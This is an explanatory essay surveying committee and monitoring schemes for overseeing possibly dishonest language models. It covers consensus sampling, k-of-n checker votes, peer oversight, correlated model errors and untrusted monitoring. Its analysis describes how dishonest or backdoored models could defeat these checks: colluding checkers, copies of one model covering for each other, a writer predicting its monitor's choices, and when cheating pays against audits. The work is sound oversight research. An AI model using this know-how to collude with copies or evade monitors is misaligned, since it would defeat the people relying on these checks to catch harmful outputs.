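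If two members of the same committee of five deliberately vote for the wrong answer, the three honest members must all be right, which happens 34% of the time instead of 84%. In a large committee where a fraction f is dishonest and honest members are right with probability p, correct votes make up about (1 − f)p of the total, and this has to exceed one half. A bare honest majority is therefore enough only if honest members never make mistakes. If they are right 70% of the time, the committee can tolerate up to about 29% dishonest members, and if they are right 90% of the time, it can tolerate about 44%.

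One version of the theorem requires only that average competence exceed one half. It covers a saboteur who always votes wrongly, since that is a voter with a competence of zero. But a dishonest model can answer correctly on every test and wrongly on the one question that matters for its goal, so its measured competence is weak evidence of how it will vote on that question.

Giving more accurate members more weight can make this worse. For independent voters, the best weight is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. If one model is right 95% of the time and four others 60%, the strong model's weight exceeds the other four combined. This is sensible if all five are honest, because the strong model alone is right 95% of the time and a simple majority only 80%, but it makes the committee depend entirely on that one model.

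Honest members can also have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a juror, one of eleven, whose evidence suggests guilt. The juror's vote matters only if the other ten split evenly, which would make the evidence six to five, too close to convict. The juror should therefore vote to acquit. If everyone reasons like this, all eleven acquit even when each has evidence of guilt. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that this happens much among people who also care about voting truthfully. Models trained only on whether the committee's verdict was right might be more prone to it, so rewarding each model for the accuracy of its own vote is presumably safer.

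### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Voting works only when matching answers can be counted. Two good programs for the same task rarely match line by line, and either could contain a security flaw that no inspection would find. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) therefore compare the probabilities that different models give to the same text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of the fragments in a text gives the probability that the model would write it. If one model has hidden something in a text, it usually gives that text a far higher probability than the other models do.

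Consensus sampling uses k models, of which the designer assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. Safe means having a very small chance of producing an unsafe output for the prompt in question. The sampler then runs for up to R rounds:

1. It picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes an output.
2. It calculates the probability of that output under each of the k models.
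3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures, divided by the average of all k.
4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose k is 5 and s is 3. For an ordinary output, the five probabilities might be 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 in a million, and the sampler accepts it 90% of the time. (Real texts are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.) Now suppose one dishonest model gives a sabotaged output a probability of 1,000 in a million, while the other four give it 1 in a million. The sampler accepts it 0.5% of the time. If two dishonest models give it the higher probability, the acceptance rate falls to 0.25%. If three do, the rate rises to 56%, because one of the three smallest probabilities now comes from a dishonest model.

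The guarantee follows from a short calculation. A model chosen at random produces a given output with probability equal to the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance that a round delivers the output is the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever models those are. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk in each round is at most the safe models' average risk, and the risk over R rounds is at most R times that. The argument holds for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

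With k = 5, s = 3, an average risk of one in a million and R = 100, the chance of an unsafe output is at most one in 10,000 per prompt, whatever the other two models do. Picking one of the five models at random could give an unsafe output 40% of the time. If the developer knew which three were safe, using only those would reduce the risk to one in a million, so not knowing can raise the risk by a factor of up to 100. Because the limit applies to each prompt separately, there could still be up to 100 unsafe outputs on average over a million prompts.

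Kalai and colleagues also describe the dishonest models' influence as equivalent to choosing one of 100 drafts that the safe models could have written, or choosing silence. That choice conveys at most log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits of information per response. All this relies on correct probabilities, so whoever runs the sampler has to calculate them from the models directly rather than accept a dishonest model's report.

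### What the sampler refuses to answer

How often the sampler abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. It is 100% if the models are identical and zero if they have no possible output in common. With three safe models out of five, each round succeeds with a probability of at least a third of the overlap. The table gives the highest abstention rate consistent with this bound.

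| Overlap of the three safe models | R = 10 (risk at most 1 in 100,000) | R = 100 (at most 1 in 10,000) | R = 1,000 (at most 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 97% | 72% | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

The risk limits are calculated over all prompts, including those that get no answer, so the risk among answers that people actually receive can be higher. At 1% overlap and R = 100, up to 3 in 10,000 of those answers could be unsafe. Resubmitting a refused prompt has the same effect as raising R. When the safe models overlap well, the actual limit is lower than the general one. At 20% overlap, the risk stays below 15 in a million however many rounds the sampler runs.

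Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler method that never abstains. It gives each output the median of the probabilities that the k models assign it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If three of five models are safe, the median always lies between the lowest and highest probability that a safe model gives, so two dishonest models can't move it outside that range. Three dishonest models can set the median themselves, so the method needs a safe majority. Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution.

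The sampler can be safe with fewer safe models because it looks only at the smallest probabilities. Suppose s is 2 and three of the five models are dishonest. For any output, the two smallest probabilities can't add up to more than the two safe models' probabilities, so the dishonest models can't force an unsafe output. But they can make the sampler refuse everything by giving almost no probability to any good output. If s is 1, a single dishonest model can do this. A safe minority can protect against bad outputs, but guaranteeing answers requires a safe majority whose output distributions overlap.

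Kalai and colleagues only partly defend the assumption that s models are safe. They think it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify one particular model, but they write that the assumption is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". It seems most plausible for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. With k = 5 and s = 3, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in three models. The assumption is much less plausible for jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety training, because some work on many models at once.

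Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, in what they describe as a sanity check. Two sources drew ordinary images, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in each of its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. With s = 2, the sampler never returned such an image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent, and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

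Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts. Small differences, such as a preference for one kind of punctuation, can add up until hardly any long text is likely under every model. The problem is milder for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Models that differ more in their training are more likely to fail separately but less likely to overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the outputs of a small model that is probably too weak to hide anything. That could increase overlap, but the scheme would depend heavily on the small model being trustworthy.

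### A successor that always answers

Refusals are a serious drawback for ordinary work, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version without them, called reliable consensus sampling. It runs the same rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists the outputs that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up the n − s largest probabilities for each, where n is the number of models, and returns the output with the highest total.

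The proposal assumes that fewer than half of the n models are dishonest. The paper calls this assumption "feasible and justified in real-world deployments" but offers no evidence for it, and concedes that the true number of safe models is unknown in practice. The stated risk limit is n times the safe models' average risk, plus a supposedly negligible term. With five models and an average risk of one in a million among the safe ones, the first term is five in a million.

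The problem is the second part, which equals the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback then picks an unsafe output. The limit of n times the average risk requires R to be at most n, so a committee of five gets at most five rounds. If two of the five are dishonest and the safe three overlap by 20%, all five rounds can fail 71% of the time. For larger committees with just over half the models safe and the same overlap, the figure stays near two thirds. The proof puts no useful limit on how often the fallback's choice is unsafe, so it doesn't establish the claimed low risk for committees like these.

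The experiments point the same way, although the paper presents them as a large improvement. They use simulated dishonest models and count how often the final answer comes from a safe model, with a refusal counting as a failure. When fewer than half the models were dishonest, consensus sampling returned an answer from a safe model 20% of the time and abstained 72% of the time, which leaves 8% from dishonest models. The successor returned 83% from safe models and 17% from dishonest ones. When the dishonest models colluded, their share was 16% under the original method and 32% under the successor. Users get many more good answers, and about twice as many from models they should not trust. (An answer from a dishonest model need not be harmful, so these figures measure exposure, not damage.)

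The paper also describes a feedback step that excludes models whose earlier outputs turned out to be unsafe. In the simulations, this step identified dishonest models with about 90% accuracy. But it depends on someone eventually recognising the unsafe outputs, and consensus sampling is meant for harms that inspection can't find.

### Requiring k approvals from n checkers

A committee can also judge an output that it didn't write. In Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, one model generates an answer, and n checkers, all copies of a single model, vote on it separately. If at least k approve, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

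In their first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave in, or went wrong in some other way, 62% of the time. Each checker approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones. If three approvals out of six are enough, a good answer passes 95% of the time and a bad one 11%. The share of bad answers among those that pass is then

(0.62 × 0.106) / (0.62 × 0.106 + 0.38 × 0.950) ≈ 15%.

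The measured failure rate was 15.6%, and a checked answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In a second test, an older model revealed a secret password 22% of the time without checkers and 3.2% of the time with them. Watts and Sokol say both tests required four approvals out of six, but their predictions match their formulas only if the threshold was three. Requiring four approvals should have reduced the failure rate in the first test to about 4%.

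The design assumes that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe, but it doesn't require most of the generator's answers to be good. If the assumption holds, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checkers rises. Watts and Sokol estimate that achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost between 109 and 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the assumption when the number of possible answers is astronomical.

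A projection to one in a trillion from 50 or 100 sampled answers deserves little confidence. A kind of bad answer that comes up 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If each checker approves this kind 80% of the time and good answers 73% of the time, stricter checking can make the result worse. Requiring 80 approvals out of 100 would remove most good answers and keep more than half of the bad ones. If all other answers are good, the bad kind would go from 1% of all answers to nearly 8% of the accepted answers.

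Watts and Sokol consider checkers that err, but don't give a limit on how many can be dishonest. With a threshold of k approvals, k dishonest checkers can approve anything, and fewer than k can still do a lot of damage. If two of the six checkers always approve bad answers, one mistaken honest checker is enough to complete the three approvals. A bad answer then passes 60% of the time instead of 11%. Raising the threshold would help, but it would then take fewer dishonest checkers to block good answers.

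### Several agents who could each prevent the harm

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, instead divide control over a sequence of decisions among agents. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before the outcome, it had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A procedure has *peer k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome it can reach, at least k agents are responsible.

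One example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory has a choice of two lakes and must dump one load of pollutant into one of them. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. One agent decides for the first three factories, then another decides for the last three. Either agent can send one load to each lake. The other agent can add at most two loads to any one lake, so no lake receives more than three. Either agent can therefore save the fish alone, which gives two-oversight. One dishonest agent can't cause harm if the other is honest and knows what to do.

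More generally, k + 1 responsible agents guard against k colluding ones, even if most agents are dishonest by a large margin, because at least one of those able to prevent the harm is honest. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control gives k-oversight, then so does some division among just k agents. Their algorithm finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the decision map. In a smaller example with three factories, where two loads kill the fish, no division gives two-oversight.

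An ordinary majority vote does not provide this kind of oversight. If three agents vote at the same time and all choose the harmful option, no single agent could have prevented the harm. The protection comes from giving each agent enough control to prevent harm, and the procedure must allow this. The six-factory example works because a lake can absorb three loads.

The result also requires a complete map of the possible decisions, with every harmful ending marked. Six two-way choices lead to 64 endings, and forty lead to about a trillion unless many paths merge. An honest agent must recognise the harmful endings and find the strategy that avoids them, which it may be unable to do in the cases where people most want help. Mohsen and Naumov's theorem shows how to arrange control once someone has chosen how many agents to assume are honest, but they don't argue that any particular number will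 be.

| Scheme | What it assumes | Do its designers defend the assumption? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | At least s of k models are safe; reliable answers also need a safe, overlapping majority | Partly; they call it unproven | Refusals, and up to R times the safe models' risk |
| Reliable consensus sampling | More than half of n models are safe | They assert it without evidence | No refusals, but more answers from dishonest models |
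| k approvals from n checkers | The answer that checkers approve most often is safe | They tested it on two tasks and say nobody can guarantee it | About 7 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the first test |
| Peer (k + 1)-oversight | At most k agents are dishonest, and the rest can find the strategy that prevents harm | No; the number is an input to the theorem | Every harm must be preventable by k + 1 different agents |

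A developer can measure refusals and costs but can't tell from them how many models are safe. Five copies of one dishonest model give every output the same five probabilities, so consensus sampling accepts the first output that any of them produces. Five identical safe models would also produce no refusals.

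## Whether models make their mistakes separately

A committee is more reliable than its members only if they tend to be wrong on different questions. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is wrong only about 2% of the time. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time. Researchers have recently measured where real models fall between these extremes. They tested models that were trying to answer correctly, so their results don't show whether models would also be dishonest together.

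### How many votes a committee is worth

The usual measure is the *effective number of votes*. Score a judge 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and call the variance of that score v. Suppose n judges have the same variance, and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of their total score is nv from the judges individually, plus n(n − 1)ρv from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average score:

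v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent judges, the variance of the average is v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, and as one vote if ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, the effective number of votes m cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added, so at ρ = 0.4 a thousand judges count as fewer than 2.5 votes.

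*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 effective votes.

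All nine judges were right on 29% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94% for the majority. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

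Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

The answer key is the annotators' majority opinion, so if the models share a reasonable minority reading of a sentence, the method counts it as a shared error. This can't explain most of the result, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. People's errors are correlated too, though less so. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent votes.

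### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Shared mistakes do the most damage to a majority vote when the mistaken models also choose the same wrong answer, because their votes then add up. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

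Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but the comparison with the best model assumes that someone already knows which model is best. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, so the vote did much better than a model picked at random, and only four models beat it. Still, 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

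Some of these errors came from the questions themselves. All 15 models failed on the same five questions. The correct option was "both" in one of them and "none" in another, and models tend to avoid such options. A third question was about a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, so no choice of models would have helped.

Larger comparisons show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. Kohli reports that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among three wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that training models to follow instructions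 strengthens the trend. If this continues, committees of better models will make fewer mistakes, but their members will share more of the mistakes that remain.

In *N-version programming*, a software engineering method, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that teams who don't talk to each other will make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. On a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because some inputs are hard for almost anyone to handle correctly. Language models have the same problem, and they have a further reason to fail together because they learn from much of the same text.

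### Questions that defeat every model

If every member of a committee gives a wrong answer, no vote or weighting that selects one of their answers can be right. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition-style mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed on the same 5.

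Grading errors may account for some of the shared failures in mathematics. Chen graded the answers with a program and acknowledges that the results are sensitive to how the program extracts answers. If it can't recognise a correct answer to a problem, every model appears to fail that problem. The best model's score of 83.6% looks low for a 2026 model on this benchmark, which suggests this may have happened.

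The form of the question matters a great deal. On 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free responses, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes guess correctly, and among dozens of models one usually does. Looking for an unknown flaw in a program is more like the free-response version. (A panel of five models graded these responses, so the graders' own shared errors could have affected the result.)

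The average correlation between models' errors doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair has exactly two of its missed questions in common. If those two questions are the same for every pair, all three models fail on them, and the majority is wrong twice. If they are different for each pair, the three models never all fail together, but the majority is wrong six times. The error rates and correlations are the same in both cases.

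To get from correlations to a committee's error rate, one therefore has to assume something about the pattern of failures. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model has a hidden score on each question, that the scores follow correlated bell curves, and that a model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If each model is right with probability α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, even an unlimited committee is wrong with probability

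Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With α = 80% and ρ = 0.4, the error rate never falls below about 9%.

Even this may be too optimistic. Chen fitted a statistical model of the same kind to all the pairwise correlations among the 67 models. It predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate.

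### Obeying every rule and still being wrong

*The Honest Quorum Problem*, by He and Yu, defines an *epistemic fault* as a wrong judgment by a participant who has followed every rule of the procedure. It works out how many approvals a committee should require when such faults can occur alongside Byzantine ones. The committee has N members, of whom at most f are Byzantine. At most e rule-following members might approve the same invalid proposal, and at most u might fail to give usable support to a valid one. The limits e and u hold only with some stated probability, such as 99%. The number of approvals required, q, must meet three conditions.

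| Aim | Condition | Result for N = 10, f = 1, e = 3, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No invalid proposal passes | q > f + e | At least 5 approvals |
| Two conflicting proposals can't both pass | 2q − N > f | At least 6 |
| A valid proposal can pass | q ≤ N − f − u | At most 7 |

Requiring six or seven approvals satisfies all three conditions. If as many as six rule-following members might share a mistake, the first condition requires at least eight approvals, so no threshold works. Honest mistakes don't affect the second condition, because a rule-following member never signs two conflicting proposals. If e and u are both zero, a workable threshold exists only when N exceeds 3f, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem.

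The first condition can be hard to meet. In Kohli's results, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 2.9% of the sentence pairs. If a developer wanted the committee to approve a wrong answer on at most 2% of such pairs, e would have to be 9. The committee would then need ten approvals, one more than it has judges, even with no Byzantine members.

He and Yu also prove that counting votes can't guarantee a valid result by itself. Any set of votes that satisfies the committee's rule could come from members who are right or from members who share a mistake, and the rule accepts the proposal either way. A guarantee needs something more, such as a trusted way to check the proposal, independent evidence that it is valid, or a limit on how many members share a mistake.

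Developers can estimate that limit from test cases with known answers. He and Yu recommend that an estimate typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if any of the models change. Like an average error rate for human judges, the estimate gives little protection if an adversary can choose the cases. For work that people can't check, there may be no known answers to test against.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, offer a partial way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models separately, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. The method misses the shared error when each model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Models trained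 to give consistent answers to such pairs make mostly this kind of mistake.

### Listing who can fail together

A threshold on the number of failures ignores which participants are likely to fail together. The alternative is to list every set of participants that might fail together and require that no two sets on the list together include everyone. Cryptographers call such a list an *adversary structure*.

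Suppose a committee consists of five copies of model A, two of model B and two of model C, and at most one of the three models is faulty on any question. If A is faulty, its five copies win a majority vote. The listed sets here are the copies of each model, and no two of them cover the whole committee, so the requirement is met. The committee can therefore use a better rule, which accepts an answer when everyone outside one of the listed sets supports it. If B and C agree, their four copies can overrule the five copies of A, which is safe because B and C can't both be faulty. Two conflicting answers can't both pass, because the two sets left out would have to cover the whole committee.

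Assuming that at most f members are faulty is a special case of this approach, in which the list contains every set of f members. The honest-majority condition, n > 2f, then means that no two sets together include all n members. The bound for the Byzantine generals problem with unsigned messages, n > 3f, means that no three sets do.

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) list possible faults in what AI reviewers share, such as a database, a document or a tool, and record which reviewers each fault could reach. They then find the smallest number of faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve a change. If three approvals out of five are enough and one outdated data feed supplies three of the reviewers, that number is one. If approval must be unanimous, a minimum of three or more means that no two faults can together reach every reviewer.

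Adding reviewers without raising the threshold never raises this number, because any group that could approve a change before can still do so. A high number may simply reflect an incomplete list of links between reviewers, since finding a missing link can lower the number but never raise it. For example, two reviewers may appear separate because they use different interfaces, even though both interfaces read the same database.

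For language models, a list organised by developer would be a poor guide. In Kohli's study, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. More fundamentally, all nine judges sometimes failed together, so a complete list would have to include the set of all nine, and no rule can meet the requirement when that set is included. Listing is therefore most useful for faults with an identifiable cause, such as a corrupted data source. For mistakes that all models might share, developers still need a measured limit like e.

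### How much chosen diversity helps

The easiest way to seek diversity is to give one model different instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, had a model attempt each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems eight times and took a majority vote. With identical prompts, it solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts that suggested different strategies scored 38, 40 and 40. Scores with identical prompts ranged from 34 to 42, so the mixtures showed no detectable benefit. Switching to a smaller model, by contrast, reduced the average to 31.

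Using models from different families helps somewhat more, but the benefit can disappear if they are less accurate. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, Gorbett and colleagues show that both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. They will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

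Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open-weight models make their mistakes separately, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by testing specific pairs than by checking the models' families.

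The same trade-off appears in voting. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes. Five belonged to one family, and their shared mistakes could outvote a better model. Bugaud therefore had each family settle on one answer before the families voted. This corrected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions that the best model had got right and the ordinary vote had got wrong, but it also gave weak families more influence. A version that favoured the stronger families gained half a percentage point on one benchmark and lost slightly more than that on another.

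Josef Chen separated the two effects by comparing models of similar accuracy. On a set of hard questions, three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. On mathematics problems the gain was two points, too small to distinguish from chance. When models were not matched for accuracy, a majority vote of three on the hard questions was on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three, across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models.

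The most encouraging result comes from choosing models by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together, since two texts with a similar structure compress into a smaller file than two dissimilar ones. They then selected the five-model committees whose responses differed most by this measure and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. Per 100 questions, these committees gave 11.4 wrong majority answers and 72.4 correct ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable committees.

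This method needs no answer key for the task, and removing one wrong answer in ten is useful. But if nine judges were each wrong 20% of the time and made their mistakes independently, voting would remove nine wrong answers in ten.

A larger gain is possible in principle, because at least one model often gives the right answer even when the vote doesn't. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3%. Nitarach suggests closing such gaps with a check that can recognise a right answer, for example by running code to test it against the conditions of the problem. Such a check helps because it doesn't repeat the models' mistakes. However, overseers often lack an independent check in the tasks where they most need a committee.

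## Untrusted monitoring: whether a model will report on its own copy

In untrusted monitoring, a developer might have one copy of a model write a large change to a program and a second copy read it and report anything suspicious to a person. If one copy is dishonest, the other probably is too, so the person may be the only honest participant, and they see very little of the work.

Untrusted monitoring cannot assume an honest majority, so it needs a different assumption. It could assume that the two copies are unable to coordinate, that the monitor is able to cover for the writer but unwilling to, or that the risk of detection is high enough to deter both from misbehaving.

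Developers who use a weaker but more trusted monitor assume it is honest and worry about its competence. Suppose the weaker model catches 30% of harmful changes, while a copy of the model that wrote them would notice 80%. The copy is the better monitor only if it reports more than 37.5% of the harmful changes it notices. It has to meet that threshold when the writer is dishonest, in which case the copy probably is too.

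### Two suspects in separate rooms

Cryptography has a precedent for getting reliable answers from two untrustworthy participants. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) considered two provers with unlimited computing power trying to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The provers may plan together for as long as they like, but once the questions begin, they can't exchange messages or see each other's exchanges with the verifier. The verifier must accept a true statement at least two thirds of the time if the provers follow the procedure, and a false one less than a third of the time whatever they do. Repeating the procedure makes both kinds of error rarer.

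The paper compares the provers to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi. An interrogator can check one story against the other by keeping the suspects in separate rooms and asking questions they couldn't anticipate.

One of the protocols shows why the separation matters. The provers share a secret list of numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. To commit to a yes-or-no answer without revealing it, the first prover combines the answer with a number from the list and sends the result. How it combines them depends on a coin toss that the verifier has shown only to the first prover. Later the second prover reveals the number, and the verifier works out the answer. To switch the answer, the second prover has to give a false number, and a different false number works for each result of the toss. The second prover doesn't know the result, so it has to guess and succeeds at most half the time. With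 20 separate commitments to the same answer, its chance falls to about one in a million. If the first prover could pass on the coin tosses, the second could cheat every time.

Keeping the provers apart can help the verifier more than knowing that one of them is honest. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later proved that two separated provers can establish the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and probably much more. Ben-Or and colleagues mention a model by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz that instead assumes one of two parties is trustworthy. It covers PSPACE, as does the original debate proposal.

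Two copies of a model can share weights without violating the no-communication rule. The theorem holds even if the provers agree on everything in advance, and identical weights are about as thorough an agreement as they could have. But the monitor has to read the other copy's work before giving its verdict, which lets one copy communicate with the other. Anything in that work can influence the verdict, including details that mean nothing to a person.

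The verifier in the theorem also knows how honest answers must fit together, but a code review has no such test. If the writer calls a change safe and the monitor agrees, their answers are consistent even if both are lying. A developer could get somewhat closer to the theorem's conditions by questioning the writer and a second copy separately, before the second copy sees the writer's explanation. But both would still have read the code, and two copies explaining away the same suspicious passage may well invent the same excuse.

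### When the risk of detection is enough

The risk of detection might deter a monitor from covering for the writer. Lindell's "covert" adversary, who avoids cheating when detection is likely enough, comes from work with Yonatan Aumann that first appeared in 2007. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) measure protection by a *deterrence factor*, ε. If a strategy lets a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p.

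In one of their protocols, a party sends ℓ scrambled versions of a computation. The recipient picks all but one at random, opens and checks them, and uses the remaining one. Someone who tampers with a single version escapes only if the recipient happens to leave that one closed. Another safeguard splits each input into m pieces, and together they give

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With ℓ and m both equal to 3, ε is one half. With both equal to 10, it is about 90%.

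The theorem guarantees a rate of detection, and whether that rate deters anyone depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Suppose cheating is worth G if nobody notices and costs L if somebody does, and that detection also cancels the gain. If the probability of detection is q, cheating doesn't pay when (1 − q)G < qL, or

q > G / (G + L).

The penalty must be larger than the gain at ε = 1/2, but only a little over a ninth of the gain at ε = 0.9. Some cheaters keep their gain even after detection, as a model would if it had already leaked a secret. The penalty L must then exceed G/q, which is twice the gain at ε = 1/2. Aumann and Lindell define the two cases separately, and compare the weaker definition to letting a caught bank robber keep the money.

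This invented example applies the inequality to a monitor that may not report. A person audits 5% of the work at random and recognises 80% of the harmful changes in it, which gives a 4% chance of detection without the monitor. The monitor reads everything and notices 80% of harmful changes. The table assumes that the audit and the monitor succeed or fail independently, and that detection cancels the gain.

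| Chance that the monitor reports what it notices | Total chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 12% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 4% | 24 |

A developer who has no idea whether the copy would report might use the second row. The writer has the same weights as the monitor, so it can probably predict what the copy will do by considering whether it would report a change like this one itself. A writer that wouldn't report is effectively in the last row. The monitor therefore does least to deter the writer in the cases where the writer is inclined to cheat.

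The theory doesn't help here because it assumes that somebody honest is watching. In Aumann and Lindell's definition, and in the shorter one that Nargis and Hasan give in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, the honest parties catch the cheating. Under untrusted monitoring, the only detection a developer can count on without further evidence is the person's 4%.

If audits have a 4% chance of catching each harmful change, a model that has to make 50 of them would be caught at least once about 87% of the time. A model that needs only one harmful change to succeed has just a 4% chance of being caught, and its success might leave nobody able to impose the penalty.

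Penalties also fall on both the writer and the monitor when they are copies of the same model. If the monitor reports the writer, the developer would naturally retrain or retire the model, including the monitor. In an ordinary firm, an employee who reports a colleague can keep their job. To give the monitor a similar reason to report, the developer would have to promise something it would still honor after losing confidence in the monitor's weights, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

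### Whether dishonesty comes one model at a time

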